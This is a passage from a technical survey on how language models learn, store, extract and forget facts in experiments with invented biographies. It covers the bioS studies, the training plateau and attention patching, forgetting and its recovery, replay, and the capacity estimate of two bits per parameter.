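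Some of it probably came from badly chosen wrong answers. One question about an absent event asks who discovered the "Waterfall Whisper phenomenon", with the options "tie", "Western and Eastern", "acoustic engineering and psychological principles" and "Thomas Bright". The model chose "tie" before training and "Thomas Bright", the only person listed, afterward. "Western and Eastern" was an option in nearly a third of all the questions. Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that the models mainly learned general patterns in the invented documents. They have since released a second set of multiple-choice questions intended to avoid these problems.

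A biography experiment has less of this problem because its program draws the attributes independently. The facts GPT-4o invented may be related, and nobody knows how much can be inferred about one event from another, so it was essential to keep some events out of training. Without that control, the rise from 31.9% to 45.3% would have looked like good evidence that the model had learned the facts.

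The biography models also had hundreds of passes over their training data, while these models had fewer than five passes over the documents. With longer training, these models might have learned more of the individual facts, but they began to recite the documents when training continued.

Fact sheets produced the smallest improvement, even though the models memorized most of them. A fact sheet lists each fact in only one wording, as a single fixed biography does. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of wording. The training set had only 66 fact sheets, so at a fixed 5% share the models trained on each one much more often than on each document.

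### Variety without natural language

At the other extreme, *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025) uses no natural language. Each of its 100 facts is a pair of tokens, a source and a target, which stand for something like a name and a birth city. A template reserves one place for the source and another for the target, and fills the rest with tokens drawn from a set of three, where the probability of each token depends on the one before. The researchers trained a four-layer transformer, with hidden states of 32 numbers, on sequences of 50 tokens.

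The researchers varied how many of ten templates each fact appeared with in training, from one to nine. They gave the model the first half of a sequence, including the source, and checked whether it put the right target in the second half. Each fact appeared about equally often in every condition, so the experiment separates the effect of template variety from that of the number of exposures.

The models eventually recalled every fact when tested with templates they had seen it in during training, however few those were. They had more trouble with new combinations of fact and template. If the templates put the source and target in different positions, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates failed on new combinations, and more training didn't help. If the positions were always the same and only the filler differed, low variety just slowed learning slightly.

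Fixed positions helped here because the test sequences used the same positions. But a question about a biography puts the name in a new context, where the fixed order of the training text doesn't help.

After about 3,000 training steps, however, the models with a medium amount of variety recalled facts best in new combinations. The models with the most varied data did worse at that point but had caught up by 16,000 steps. A developer who can make only a few passes over some documents might therefore do better with a handful of rewritten versions than with dozens, though the experiment varied three filler tokens, and the result may not carry over to real documents.

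Behnia and colleagues also looked for the part of the network responsible for the failure. They took a model trained on low-variety data, froze everything except the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into a prediction, and retrained that layer on highly varied data. Accuracy hardly improved. When they instead took a model trained on varied data and retrained only its output layer on low-variety data, it worked perfectly. Letting the rest of that network train on the low-variety data too made it worse.

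This resembles the name probe's results for models trained on single biographies, but the cause can't be exactly the same. Each sequence in *Facts in Stats* contains only one fact, so the model can't use another fact as a key. Even with one template per fact, the template only narrows the target to about ten possibilities, and the model needs the source to choose among them. The models seem to have learned to use the source only together with the template. So a model's recall of a fact can depend on the surrounding text even when that text alone doesn't identify the fact.

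### Other networks trained from scratch

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their extraction experiments on bioS and bioR with the Llama architecture. They trained these models from random parameters, using the same numbers of layers, attention heads and hidden dimensions as in their GPT-2 models. The results were similar. They ran the probes only on GPT-2, so their evidence about where models store attributes is limited to that architecture.

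In a follow-up, they also tried the Mistral architecture, models of up to a billion parameters and a population of 20 million people, and again report similar results. Zucchet and colleagues replaced attention with a recurrent network called Hawk, which processes text by updating a running memory. It went through the same stages of learning as their transformers, so the stages don't depend on attention.

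### Later facts are harder to recall in pretrained models

All these networks were trained from scratch. A model already trained on English text might be better at connecting "She had a job at Microsoft" to a name several sentences earlier. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Elusive Clues in Knowledge Learning by Contrasting Attention of Language Models*, tested this by training four pretrained models on biographies in one fixed format and then asking questions about the people. The table gives the share of exact-match answers, listing the attributes in the order they appeared in the biographies.

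| Model | Birth date | Birth city | University | Major | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 99% | 12% | 54% | 15% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | 100% | 51% | 89% | 63% |
| Llama 3 8B | 82% | 91% | 20% | 34% | 9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 98% | 95% | 36% | 73% | 66% |

The pretrained models did much better than the original bioS models trained on single biographies. Within each family, larger models did better. But even Llama 3 70B, with more than 500 times as many parameters as the smaller bioS network, got a third of the employers wrong.

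Accuracy generally falls through the biography, but every model did better on majors than on universities, which came earlier. University names are long, and under exact matching any error makes the answer wrong. The general decline still seems to depend on position, since Gao and colleagues found the same trend after moving the attributes. Saito and colleagues' experiment with the birthday sentence, described earlier, gave the same result in Llama 2.

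Gao and colleagues attribute the decline to distance, arguing that models have trouble linking a fact to a name many tokens earlier. The same pattern would appear if models relied on the facts in between. The full-name version of bioS helps separate the two explanations because it puts the name next to each fact but keeps the earlier facts in place. It removed only part of the failure, so distance is probably not the whole explanation.

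Attention measurements suggest that distance and the other facts both contribute. At the word just before the employer, the models attended most to words such as "professional" and "role", then to the facts between the name and the employer. The name received very little attention in the smaller models and somewhat more in the larger ones.

Gao and colleagues used this difference to choose which words to delete from the training text. They made extra copies of each biography with many of the tokens missing, but were more likely to keep the tokens to which a larger model paid more attention than a smaller one. These were often parts of the name. In Llama 3 70B, accuracy rose from 42% to 90% for universities and from 66% to 96% for employers. Gemma 2 2B improved much less, from 17% to 25% and from 18% to 32%. (The starting scores differ somewhat from those in the table because they come from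 separate training runs.)

Deleting tokens at random was less reliable and lowered accuracy on universities in three of the four models. At deletion rates of 60% or 70%, many copies must have lost part of the person's name along with the distracting facts. Saito and colleagues had more success replacing tokens at random.

Fact extraction can improve even when the words and their order stay the same. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) reports that adding random extra spaces to the training biographies raised Qwen 2 1.5B's exact-match accuracy from 7.1% to 15.2%, and combining three formatting changes raised it to 24.3%. These changes left all the earlier facts available as keys, so the model must also have been relying on the exact sequence of tokens. In bioS, translating biographies into French raised accuracy to about 40%, nearly as much as writing five English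 versions did.

The choice of questions can hide the effect of a fact's position in a document. When Saito and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to write questions about Wikipedia articles on films, most answers came from near the beginning of the article. Average accuracy would therefore have been a poor measure of accuracy on facts near the end, so they scored each position separately. Researchers who use a language model to write questions about whole documents may need to do the same.

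### Independent reruns and released code

No other group appears to have published a full rerun of the original study, with networks trained from scratch on several versions of the biographies and then fine-tuned on questions. Several groups have repeated parts of it. Allen-Zhu and Li cite work by Jiang and colleagues as confirming their results in a pretrained Llama 7B model. Zhang and colleagues, whose work an earlier section described, compared mixed training with training on biographies first and questions afterward, also in pretrained models.

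Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) report the closest repetition from scratch in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*. They generated biographies of 10,000 people with the bioS method and trained GPT-2 networks of 20 to 210 million parameters on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people. After 100 passes over the data, the networks scored about 80% on questions about the other half, close to the 86.6% from mixed training in the original experiment.

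The two figures are not strictly comparable. Krishnan and colleagues scored answers by their overlap with the correct text, so "Durham" without the state would earn partial credit. They also gave about a sixth of the people ten times as many biographies, with newly chosen templates, which may have improved the model's answers about everyone else. Because they used only mixed training, they did not test the central failure, which occurs when the model is trained on the questions only after the biographies.

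Their main subject was unlearning, or training a model to lose particular knowledge, and they found that it can also leave a fact memorized but not extractable. After they trained the networks to stop answering questions about some people's employers, accuracy on those questions fell below 20%, but the networks could still complete many of the biographies correctly, especially for people with more biographies. The gap between the two tests was wider in larger networks.

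Another group rebuilt the data on a larger scale for *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), with biographies of 200,000 people and 50 sentence templates. They pretrained a model on the biographies and fine-tuned it on questions, as in the original, but used it to study how models forget when they learn new tasks.

Much of the later work comes with material that others can reuse. Krishnan and colleagues released their code and data, and their paper lists the attribute values and templates. Gao and colleagues also released code and data, and Saito and colleagues published their datasets. Kirchenbauer and colleagues released their documents, questions and pipeline, so other researchers can generate new events once models have trained on the current ones. Behnia and colleagues' experiments are small enough to run on the free version of Google Colab, which runs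 code on Google's computers.

A full rerun of the bioS comparison would not take much compute either. Pretraining the 124-million-parameter network once takes about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter for each training token. A single modern data-center GPU can do that in less than a day.

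## What happens over the course of training

Most of the experiments so far tested models only after training had ended. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet and colleagues at ETH Zürich and Google DeepMind tested a small model repeatedly during training. The model learned nothing about any individual for a long stretch, then began to link people to their attributes. Within a few hundred steps of later training on new people, it lost much of what it had learned. Several groups have since tried to explain both results. Their work is also relevant to whether a model that can no longer give a fact has lost it or still stores it but cannot retrieve it.

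### Measuring knowledge without asking questions

The model was an eight-layer transformer with 44 million non-embedding parameters. By default it trained for 16,000 steps on 64,000 invented people, with 128 biographies per step. Each person therefore appeared about 32 times, compared with about 540 in bioS.

The researchers measured how well the model predicted the attribute values in biographies, rather than asking it questions. Their main measure was the attribute loss, which is −ln p if the model gives the correct value a probability of p. For a value of several tokens, this is the sum of the losses on its tokens. The researchers averaged the loss over the six attributes and many test biographies. A model that was certain of every fact would have a loss of zero.

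The program draws each value with equal probability, so a model that knows nothing about individuals does best by spreading its prediction evenly over the n possible values. Its loss is then ln n, which is the no-knowledge baseline.

| Attribute | Possible values (n) | ln n |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 74,400 (200 years × 12 months × 31 days) | 11.2 |
| Birthplace | 800 | 6.7 |
| Current location | 800 | 6.7 |
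| Employer | 500 | 6.2 |
| University | 200 | 5.3 |
| Major | 100 | 4.6 |
| Mean | | 6.8 |

The baseline is therefore about 6.8 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), the uncertainty of a choice among about 880 equally likely values. To get below 6.8, a model has to have learned information about particular people. A loss above 6.8 means that the model is confidently predicting wrong values.

### Three phases

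At the start of training, the attribute loss drops quickly to the baseline. By then the model has learned that a major follows "holds a degree in" and which majors exist. The loss then stays flat during a plateau in which the model gets almost no attributes right. In the last phase, the loss falls again as the model gradually learns who has which attributes.

The same phases appeared when the researchers changed the learning rate, weight decay, batch size, number of people or model size. The length of the plateau depended more on the data than on model size.

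The length of the plateau depended mainly on the number of people. Between 4,000 and 256,000 people, it grew almost in proportion to the population. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears, so the plateau ended after roughly the same number of exposures per person, whatever the population size.

Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations, one statistical and one based on optimization. In the statistical explanation, a single biography of James Frida Zhu, one of their invented people, isn't enough to establish that "Statistics" goes with his name in particular. The model needs to be trained on several of his biographies before it can detect that his major never changes. In the optimization explanation, the parameters may be near a saddle point during the plateau. Training changes the parameters by following the slope of the loss downhill, and near a saddle point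 that slope is almost zero even though the loss can still be reduced. The near-proportional growth favors the statistical explanation, but it doesn't show what changes inside the network while the loss is flat.

Simpler models go through similar stages. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on artificial subjects, and it learned to predict an attribute of the right type before it learned to predict the exact attribute. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) mathematically derives an intermediate "hallucination stage" for a simplified model. In larger models, the last phase may not be a single event, since *The Future of Facts* reports that models become able to recall a fact and to recognize it at different points in training.

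### Training with borrowed attention

To predict "Statistics", the model has to carry information from the name, "James Frida Zhu", to the word just before the answer. When the prediction is wrong, training sends the error back along the same paths. If attention at that word goes mostly to "holds a degree in", the error mostly changes how the network processes those words, and little of it reaches the name. Zucchet and colleagues therefore suspected that learning stalls until the model attends to the name.

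They tested this with a method they call attention patching:

1. They trained a reference model and saved copies of it at several points, from step 0 to step 16,000.
2. They started a new model from the same initial parameters and paired it with one of the saved copies.
3. Both models read the same biographies. At every layer, the new model used the saved copy's attention pattern, meaning the numbers that determine how much each token takes from each earlier one, instead of its own.
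4. The new model learned everything else as usual, while the saved copy stayed frozen.

The new model had no plateau when it was given attention patterns from after the reference model's plateau. Patterns from later in training generally worked better, and most of the improvement came from changes during the plateau. The reference model was therefore making progress during its plateau, even though its predictions weren't improving.

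Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 broke the trend and were much worse than those of an untrained model. An untrained model attends about equally to all the preceding text, so the name gets some attention. In the first phase, the model learns to predict a typical major from words like "holds a degree in" and shifts its attention toward them. This is enough to reach the baseline, but it leaves the name with less attention than before training. The researchers' measurements fit this account. When the model was about to predict an attribute, its attention to the name was low in the first phase and rose throughout the plateau.

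Patching shows that useful attention patterns form during the plateau, but not which patterns they are. The researchers think these patterns belong to the part of the recall circuit that extracts a fact from the name. They acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and rests on a simplified picture of the network. The evidence also leaves out what each token passes on, which matters because even heavy attention to a token has no effect if the token contributes nothing. Another part of the circuit, which gathers the pieces of a name at its last token, formed within a few hundred steps. This early formation may be peculiar to these biographies, where recognizing the person also helps the model predict which sentence comes next.

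Slow changes in attention also precede sudden improvement on other tasks. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) trained shallow transformers on problems such as adding up the numbers in a moving window. The models' attention improved gradually while the loss was flat, and the loss dropped only afterward.

### Names are rarer than templates

Wang, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models*, also found a plateau when they trained Pythia-160M on invented biographies. The plateau appeared regardless of how many biographies each person had. They attribute it to how often the model sees each token.

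Their theory describes a one-layer transformer that gives each possible answer o a score

score(o) = Σₛ zₛ · yₒₛ,

where the sum runs over the tokens s in the text, yₒₛ is how strongly token s supports answer o, and zₛ is the attention that s receives. Training changes a token's y values only when that token appears. Template words appear far more often than any name, so the model learns what they predict much sooner. By this account, a model on the plateau has finished learning from the templates and has barely begun on the names.

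To test the idea, Wang and colleagues compared a copy of the model saved during the plateau with a fully trained one. The plateau copy gave more similar answers to the same template for different people, as it would if it mostly ignored the name. But a model that had not yet learned to attend to names would do the same, so the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

Two other results favor attention as the bottleneck. The theory assumes that the y values change much faster than attention, yet using a trained model's attention was enough to remove the plateau. The theory also treats the tokens of a name separately. In *How do language models learn facts?*, the names come from fixed lists of 900 first and middle names and 1,000 last names. Adding people therefore makes each full name rarer but leaves "James" or "Zhu" about as common as before. The plateau still gets longer,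 so the model seems to need repeated exposure to each full name. Wang and colleagues say that their theory does not explain how a network combines several tokens into one concept.

The theory does suggest why a model might come to prefer names. If η_Z and η_Y are the learning rates for attention and for the y values, the quantity

zₛ² / η_Z − Σₒ yₒₛ² / η_Y

stays constant for each token during training. A token therefore gains attention only as its y values grow, and in the trained model the most attention goes to tokens that narrow down the answer. The researchers use this to explain why varied biographies help. With more biographies per person, each template occurs with more different answers, becomes less informative and loses attention to the name.

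Their experiments show the expected difference. Pythia-160M trained on five biographies per person gave 81.3% of attributes exactly when completing biographies in new wordings, compared with 2.7% when trained on one biography each. It also attended more to names. But the theory's explanation is doubtful for some attributes. The dataset has 100 templates per attribute and 100,000 people, so even with one biography each, about 1,000 people share each template. If an attribute has around a hundred possible values, nearly all of them already occur with every template. The single-biography model seems more likely to have learned which template belonged to which person, which the theory cannot represent because it scores tokens one at a time.

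### A few very common people

Real text mentions some people more often than others. To imitate this, Zucchet and colleagues ranked their invented people and drew the person at rank i with probability proportional to i^−α. Everyone appears equally often when α = 0, while at α = 1 the person at rank 10 appears a tenth as often as the person at rank 1.

Making the distribution less even shortened the plateau, up to a point. The best values of α were between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. Above that range the plateau got longer again, probably because the model overfitted to the most common people.

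With 64,000 people and α = 0.7, the most common 1% of people account for about 23% of the biographies. Over 16,000 steps, the most common person appears about 23,000 times and the least common about 10 times, whereas uniform sampling would show each person 32 times. The model can learn where to attend from the people who appear often, and this also works for the rest because everyone's biographies use the same kinds of sentences.

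After the plateau, an even distribution is best. With uneven data, the model now learns slowly about the people who appear rarely, who make up most of the population. This lowers the final score because every person counts equally. Uneven data therefore helped most when training was short or the population was large, because the plateau then took up more of the training time.

Simply sampling one group of people 2 to 16 times as often as the others had similar benefits. The researchers think this partly explains why celebrities helped in bioS. It can't fully explain it, because the bioS models trained without celebrities memorized almost everything but still failed the questions.

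Since the two phases favor different data, Zucchet and colleagues also tried changing the distribution during training. In their warm-up schedule, the model first trains on a subset of people and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, the best version they tried reached 94.9% accuracy. Training on fewer people throughout was less effective. A model trained on 83,000 people learned 97.7% of their attributes, or 63.3% of the attributes of the full population. The best warm-up settings for 128,000 people were at the edge of the range they tested, so a longer warm-up on more people might do even better.

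*The emergence of sparse attention* (2025) found a related benefit of repetition. Transformers learned to look up an item given earlier in the same text sooner when training examples were repeated. This ability appeared at the same time as attention to the relevant tokens increased.

Zucchet and colleagues suggest that developers could use synthetic data early in pretraining, because a model retains few of the facts it sees before the plateau ends. The biography experiments can't show how much this would help. Web data already resembles the uneven distribution, with a few famous names appearing constantly from the first steps, so a model trained on it may learn to attend to names very early.

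### Confident answers about strangers

The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who had never appeared in its training data. The best prediction for these unfamiliar people spreads probability over all possible values, which gives a loss of 6.8. But shortly after the plateau ended, as the model began to learn about the people in its data, its loss on unfamiliar people rose above 6.8 because it had started to assign them particular birthplaces and employers. If a wrong guess leaves the correct birthplace with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the loss on it is 9.2, compared with 6.7 for an even spread over the 800 cities.

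The model was still less confident about people who weren't in its training data than about those who were. A developer could use this difference to detect some invented answers, though it is clearer on average than in individual cases. Increasing the population gradually during training made little difference to the effect.

A likely reason is that a new full name usually combines first, middle and last names that the model has already seen in other people's biographies. If the network looks up facts by how similar a name is to the names it has stored, a new name will partly match many of them and bring up pieces of the facts stored with them. Zucchet and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as a network of fixed size stores more people, because the stored names then lie closer together.

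### Adding new people

Training the finished model further on only biographies of new people made its performance on the original 64,000 collapse within a few hundred steps, when it had still learned very little about the new people. The collapse was worse when there were more new people. With longer training the model learned about them, but much more slowly than it had forgotten the original people. Even when its loss on the original people was close to the baseline, it still got some of their attributes right, so it hadn't forgotten everything.

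The damage came from names that the model had never seen, not from further training by itself. Another run trained the model on biographies of 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared eight times as often as the others. The model knew those 8,000 well and about half of the attributes of the others. Further training on the others raised that share to almost 70%, without a sudden collapse.

Zucchet and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to the feed-forward layers, for two reasons. The model's attention patterns hardly changed during fine-tuning on 4,000 new people. A tiny network with 256 hidden neurons and no attention also behaved similarly. It learned to match 8,192 random keys, standing for names, to 30 possible values, and forgot many of the matches when it trained on new ones.

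The tiny network shows that a collapse doesn't require attention, but it doesn't show where the damage occurs in a transformer. Stable attention patterns are also incomplete evidence, because they depend only on the weights that determine where each token attends, not on those that determine what information it collects there.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tested the layers separately in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model pretrained on ordinary text. They fine-tuned it on 8,000 factual questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not, then tested it on other questions it had reliably answered before fine-tuning.

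| Parameters that training could change | Accuracy on the new facts | Accuracy on old facts not in the fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Training only the feed-forward layers produced both the learning of new facts and nearly all the forgetting of old ones. When only the attention layers could change, the model learned the question format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept the old ones. These results, from a larger model and real facts, agree with the diagnosis from the biography experiments.

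### Lost facts that come back

In a few of their runs, Zucchet and colleagues noticed that performance on the original people improved again after the collapse, although those people had not reappeared in the data. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, designed an experiment to produce this effect reliably.

In one experiment, researchers split the possible answers for each attribute into two halves. People in group A had answers from one half, such as Boston, and people in group B had answers from the other. After pretraining a transformer on both groups, the researchers fine-tuned it on new people whose answers all came from group B's half. Accuracy on group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. Accuracy on group B was mostly unaffected at first. Because the fine-tuning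 data contained nothing about group A, the recovery implies that the group's facts must have survived the collapse.

Palit and colleagues explain the collapse with a small network in which each fact has a key

k = √c · μ + √(1 − c) · e.

Here μ is a direction shared by all facts, e is a direction specific to one fact, and c sets how much the keys have in common. In the biographies, the shared part comes from asking about everyone's hometown in similar words. Training on new facts then moves the hidden state of every old fact at a rate of approximately

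−c × (the average error gradient of the new facts).

If the new answers all lie in B's half, the errors have a common direction, and all the old hidden states shift together toward that half. Group A's facts stay distinct, but answers from the wrong half now outscore the right ones. At the lowest point of the collapse, the network still ranked the correct answer first among the answers in A's half for most of group A's facts. If the new answers come from both halves, the errors mostly cancel and the collapse disappears.

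The recovery depends on normalization, a standard step in transformers that rescales each hidden state to a fixed size. Because of it, the size s of the common shift changes in proportion to

σ(σ·g_shared − s·g_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2).

In this expression, σ is the size of the part of the hidden state that is specific to a new fact. The terms g_shared and g_own measure how much the shared direction and the specific part favor the correct answer over the model's current prediction. At first g_own is negative because the model is confidently wrong about the new people, so a larger shift reduces the loss by suppressing the wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, g_own is positive and the shift interferes with the correct answers, so training reverses it, which also brings back the old facts. In this model, the confident errors about new people that Zucchet and colleagues observed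 therefore contribute to the collapse.

An intervention in the full transformer supports this account. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the output scores of group A's facts, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. That decline comes from changes specific to each fact, which accumulate and don't reverse.

The mechanism also operates, at least in part, in a model trained on ordinary text. The researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B on new facts whose answers did not overlap with those of facts it could already complete. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned companies, cities, countries and languages, recall of the old facts fell and then recovered. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts kept falling. The model can partly guess a product's manufacturer from its name, so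 the shared shift continues to help with the new facts and training does not undo it.

In both cases, the researchers recovered most of the lost facts by removing, from the change to each weight matrix, the single direction in which the matrix had changed most. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. So even the facts that never came back by themselves were mostly still stored in the model.

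These facts were stored but not extractable, though for a different reason than in bioS. The model had linked them to the right names and could recall them until training on new facts made wrong answers score higher than the right ones. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* had already shown that brief training on a few old examples can restore facts that seem lost. The newer experiments show that restoring them doesn't always require old examples.

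However, the account doesn't fully explain the original collapse. Zucchet and colleagues gave their new people attributes from the same lists as the old ones, and Palit and colleagues saw only a slow, steady decline when the lists were shared. Their main transformer also had no feed-forward layers, so most of the shift was in the attention weights that determine what information a token passes on. The split-answer experiment still showed the same three stages when feed-forward layers were added. The learning rate may explain some of the disagreement, since higher rates made the collapse deeper.

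The similarity of the new names to old ones may explain more of the forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of up to a million invented places. Some had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random codes like "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases, but its accuracy on old facts fell by 39 percentage points with a million assembled names and by at most 4 with codes.

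They then tested two intermediate kinds of name, made by replacing one or two pieces of a name with pieces of a code. With 10,000 new facts, the model forgot more when the new names were more similar to real cities, as measured in the model before fine-tuning. Forgetting rose from 2.1 points for codes to 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points for increasingly name-like versions. Synthetic biographies are close to the worst case by this measure, because new people's names come from the same lists as everyone else's, so they may exaggerate how much a model forgets when it learns about something unlike what it already knows.

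### Protecting the old facts

One common remedy adds a penalty for changing parameters that mattered for the old data. In elastic weight consolidation, the extra loss is

(k/2) Σᵢ ωᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the old value of parameter i, ωᵢ is its estimated importance, and k sets the strength of the penalty. Wang and colleagues argue from their theory that this slows forgetting but hardly changes where training ends up. Replay, which mixes old text into the new training data, does change the end point, because the model can then reach a low loss only by predicting both.

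The tests of both remedies used Qwen2.5-0.5B, which first learned about 100,000 people and then about 20,000 new ones. Before training on the new people, the model gave about 83% of attributes exactly when completing biographies in new wordings. In every test with replay, old material made up 10% of the training data.

| Protection for the old facts | Original people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 65.2% |
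| Elastic weight consolidation, weakest penalty tested | 4.5% | 39.7% |
| Replay of text that the model generated from a special token | 40.5% | 74.5% |
| Replay of text that the model generated from snippets of the new data | 44.8% | 75.3% |
| Replay of two biographies for each of half the original people | 59.7% | 82.0% |
| Replay of one biography for every original person | 78.1% | 84.2% |

The penalty preserved nothing and made the new facts harder to learn. The theoretical claim can't hold for every penalty strength, because a strong enough penalty must keep the model from changing. Kaplan and colleagues did find that a stronger penalty on changes to the parameters reduced forgetting, but only by impairing the learning of new facts.

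They had more success with a penalty on changes to the model's predictions. After one pass over questions that the model could already answer, they froze a copy of it. They then trained the model on old and new facts together, penalizing it when its predictions moved away from the copy's. Accuracy on other old facts fell by about 2 percentage points from its peak instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts. If forgetting comes from a shift toward the new answers, as the experiments with group A suggest, it makes sense to restrain the predictions directly, because how far the parameters move doesn't determine whether such a shift occurs.

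Replay was the most effective protection in the table, but Zucchet and colleagues found that it reduced the final loss of old knowledge without preventing the initial drop. The two results are compatible because Wang and colleagues report accuracy at the end of training, when the model has had time to recover.

Replaying every person's facts once prevented more forgetting than replaying half of them twice, with about the same amount of text. When only half were replayed, that half is unlikely to have scored much above the original 83%, so the other half must have averaged about 36%, compared with 5% without replay. Replaying some people's facts therefore seems to help the model retain access to other people's facts, as one would expect if much of the forgetting is a shift common to all of them.

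Replay can also fail if the model has no room for more information. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Forgetting in Language Models* that replaying a model's own generated text almost eliminated forgetting, except in small models that had trained so long that they were nearly full. A model with 6 million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English.

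The biography model forgot the original people while most of its capacity was unused. Each person's six attributes have a combined uncertainty of 40.7 nats, or about 59 bits, which comes to 3.8 million bits for 64,000 people. At two bits per parameter, the estimate from *Physics of Language Models*, the model's 44 million parameters could hold more than 20 times as much.

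## How much a model stores, alone and amid web text

The estimate of two bits per parameter comes from the 2024 part of *Physics of Language Models*, for which Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. The estimate shows how much spare capacity the first bioS models had, but it applies to models trained only on biographies. When most of the training text comes from the web, a model with ample capacity can fail to learn any of the biographies.

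### Counting knowledge in bits

One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so a fact with n equally likely values carries log₂ n bits. A bioS biography contains the following amounts of information.

| Item | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
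| Work city | follows from the employer | 0 |
| Pronoun (two options in this study) | 2 | 1.00 |
| Total | | 47.6 |

A model's stored knowledge is the uncertainty it removes relative to the no-knowledge baseline. If the model gives "Durham, NC" a probability of one half as Marisol Dean Hartwick's birth city, one bit of uncertainty remains, so it has stored 6.64 of the 7.64 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li add up the loss only on names and attribute values, because stock phrases such as "She grew up in" carry no knowledge about anyone.

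Names count because the model has to learn which of the 160 million possible names belong to people in the data. For N people and a model with P parameters, the number of bits per parameter is

R = N × [(log₂ N₀ − ℓ_name) + (log₂ S₀ − ℓ_value)] / P.

Here N₀ is 160 million and log₂ S₀ is the 47.6 bits from the table. The two ℓ terms are the model's average losses, in bits, on a person's name and on all of that person's attributes. Even a perfect model can't predict whose biography comes next, so ℓ_name never falls below log₂ N. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, apart from smaller terms, the parameters must contain at least as many bits as the numerator.

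### Two bits per parameter

The main experiments used GPT-2 models with 1 million to 500 million parameters and biographies of 10,000 to 10 million people. Each exposure to a person used a new biography, with new templates and a new sentence order. After 1,000 exposures per person, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. If a dataset required no more than 1.8 bits per parameter, the model learned nearly all of it. Depth and width made little difference, except that one-layer models did slightly worse.

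When each fact appeared only 100 times in training, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter. Storing facts that appear 100 times therefore takes about twice as many parameters as storing the same number of facts that appear 1,000 times.

Llama and Mistral networks also reached about 2 bits after 1,000 exposures, as did GPT-2 networks without feed-forward layers. Attention layers can evidently store facts too, although studies of web-trained models find recall mainly in the feed-forward layers. After 100 exposures, removing the feed-forward layers cut capacity by more than a third, and GPT-2 stored about 1.3 times as much as Llama and Mistral. The 2025 part of *Physics of Language Models* therefore compares architectures at 100 exposures. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies the same measure to models that run their layers repeatedly.

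Rounding the trained parameters to 8-bit numbers barely reduced the models' capacity, so the models used about a quarter of the space that 8-bit numbers offer. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

The amount stored hardly depended on how varied the text was. Models stored close to 2 bits per parameter whether they were trained on one fixed biography per person or on 40 Llama-written biographies of each person, repeated 25 times. The Llama text did slightly worse, probably because its extra details also take up space. However, bits per parameter measures only what a model has memorized, and facts from the single fixed biographies were almost impossible to extract. Models trained on the varied biographies could extract nearly everything they had memorized, except that models at the limit of their capacity had about 1.2 times lower accuracy on questions.

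They also calculate that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they believe is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. The 14 billion figure follows from the experiments if every fact gets 1,000 exposures. The comparison is much less certain, because it assumes that the 20.5 billion words in those sources contain, on average, less than 0.7 bits of knowledge per word.

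### Spare room in the first bioS models

The five independent attributes carry 46.6 bits per person, or about 4.7 million bits for 100,000 people. Choosing 100,000 names out of 160 million takes about 1.2 million more bits. The formula above gives 1.06 million because it leaves out a small term. At 2 bits per parameter, about 3 million parameters could store all of this.

The model that recited the biographies but failed the questions had 124 million parameters, about forty times the requirement. This ratio is slightly too high, because many of those parameters represent tokens that never occur in the biographies. Excluding them leaves 88 million, still about thirty times the requirement.

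Other corrections still leave the model with enough capacity, so lack of space was not the obstacle. The model saw each biography about 540 times, so its capacity was probably between 1 and 2 bits per parameter. It also had to memorize which template each sentence used, and six choices among about 50 templates add roughly 34 bits per person. That brings the total to about 9 million bits, which would fit in 9 million parameters even at 1 bit per parameter.

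*Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) trained models with 35 million parameters on biographies of 15,000 invented people and on question-answer pairs about them. Accuracy on the biographies rose when each format had its own set of tokens, and the paper concludes that the two formats had been competing for limited capacity. But at 2 bits per parameter, a model of that size could store the facts about more than a million bioS people. Unless the profiles were far longer than those in bioS, the two formats were probably competing for something other than storage space.

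### Higher estimates and apparent exceptions

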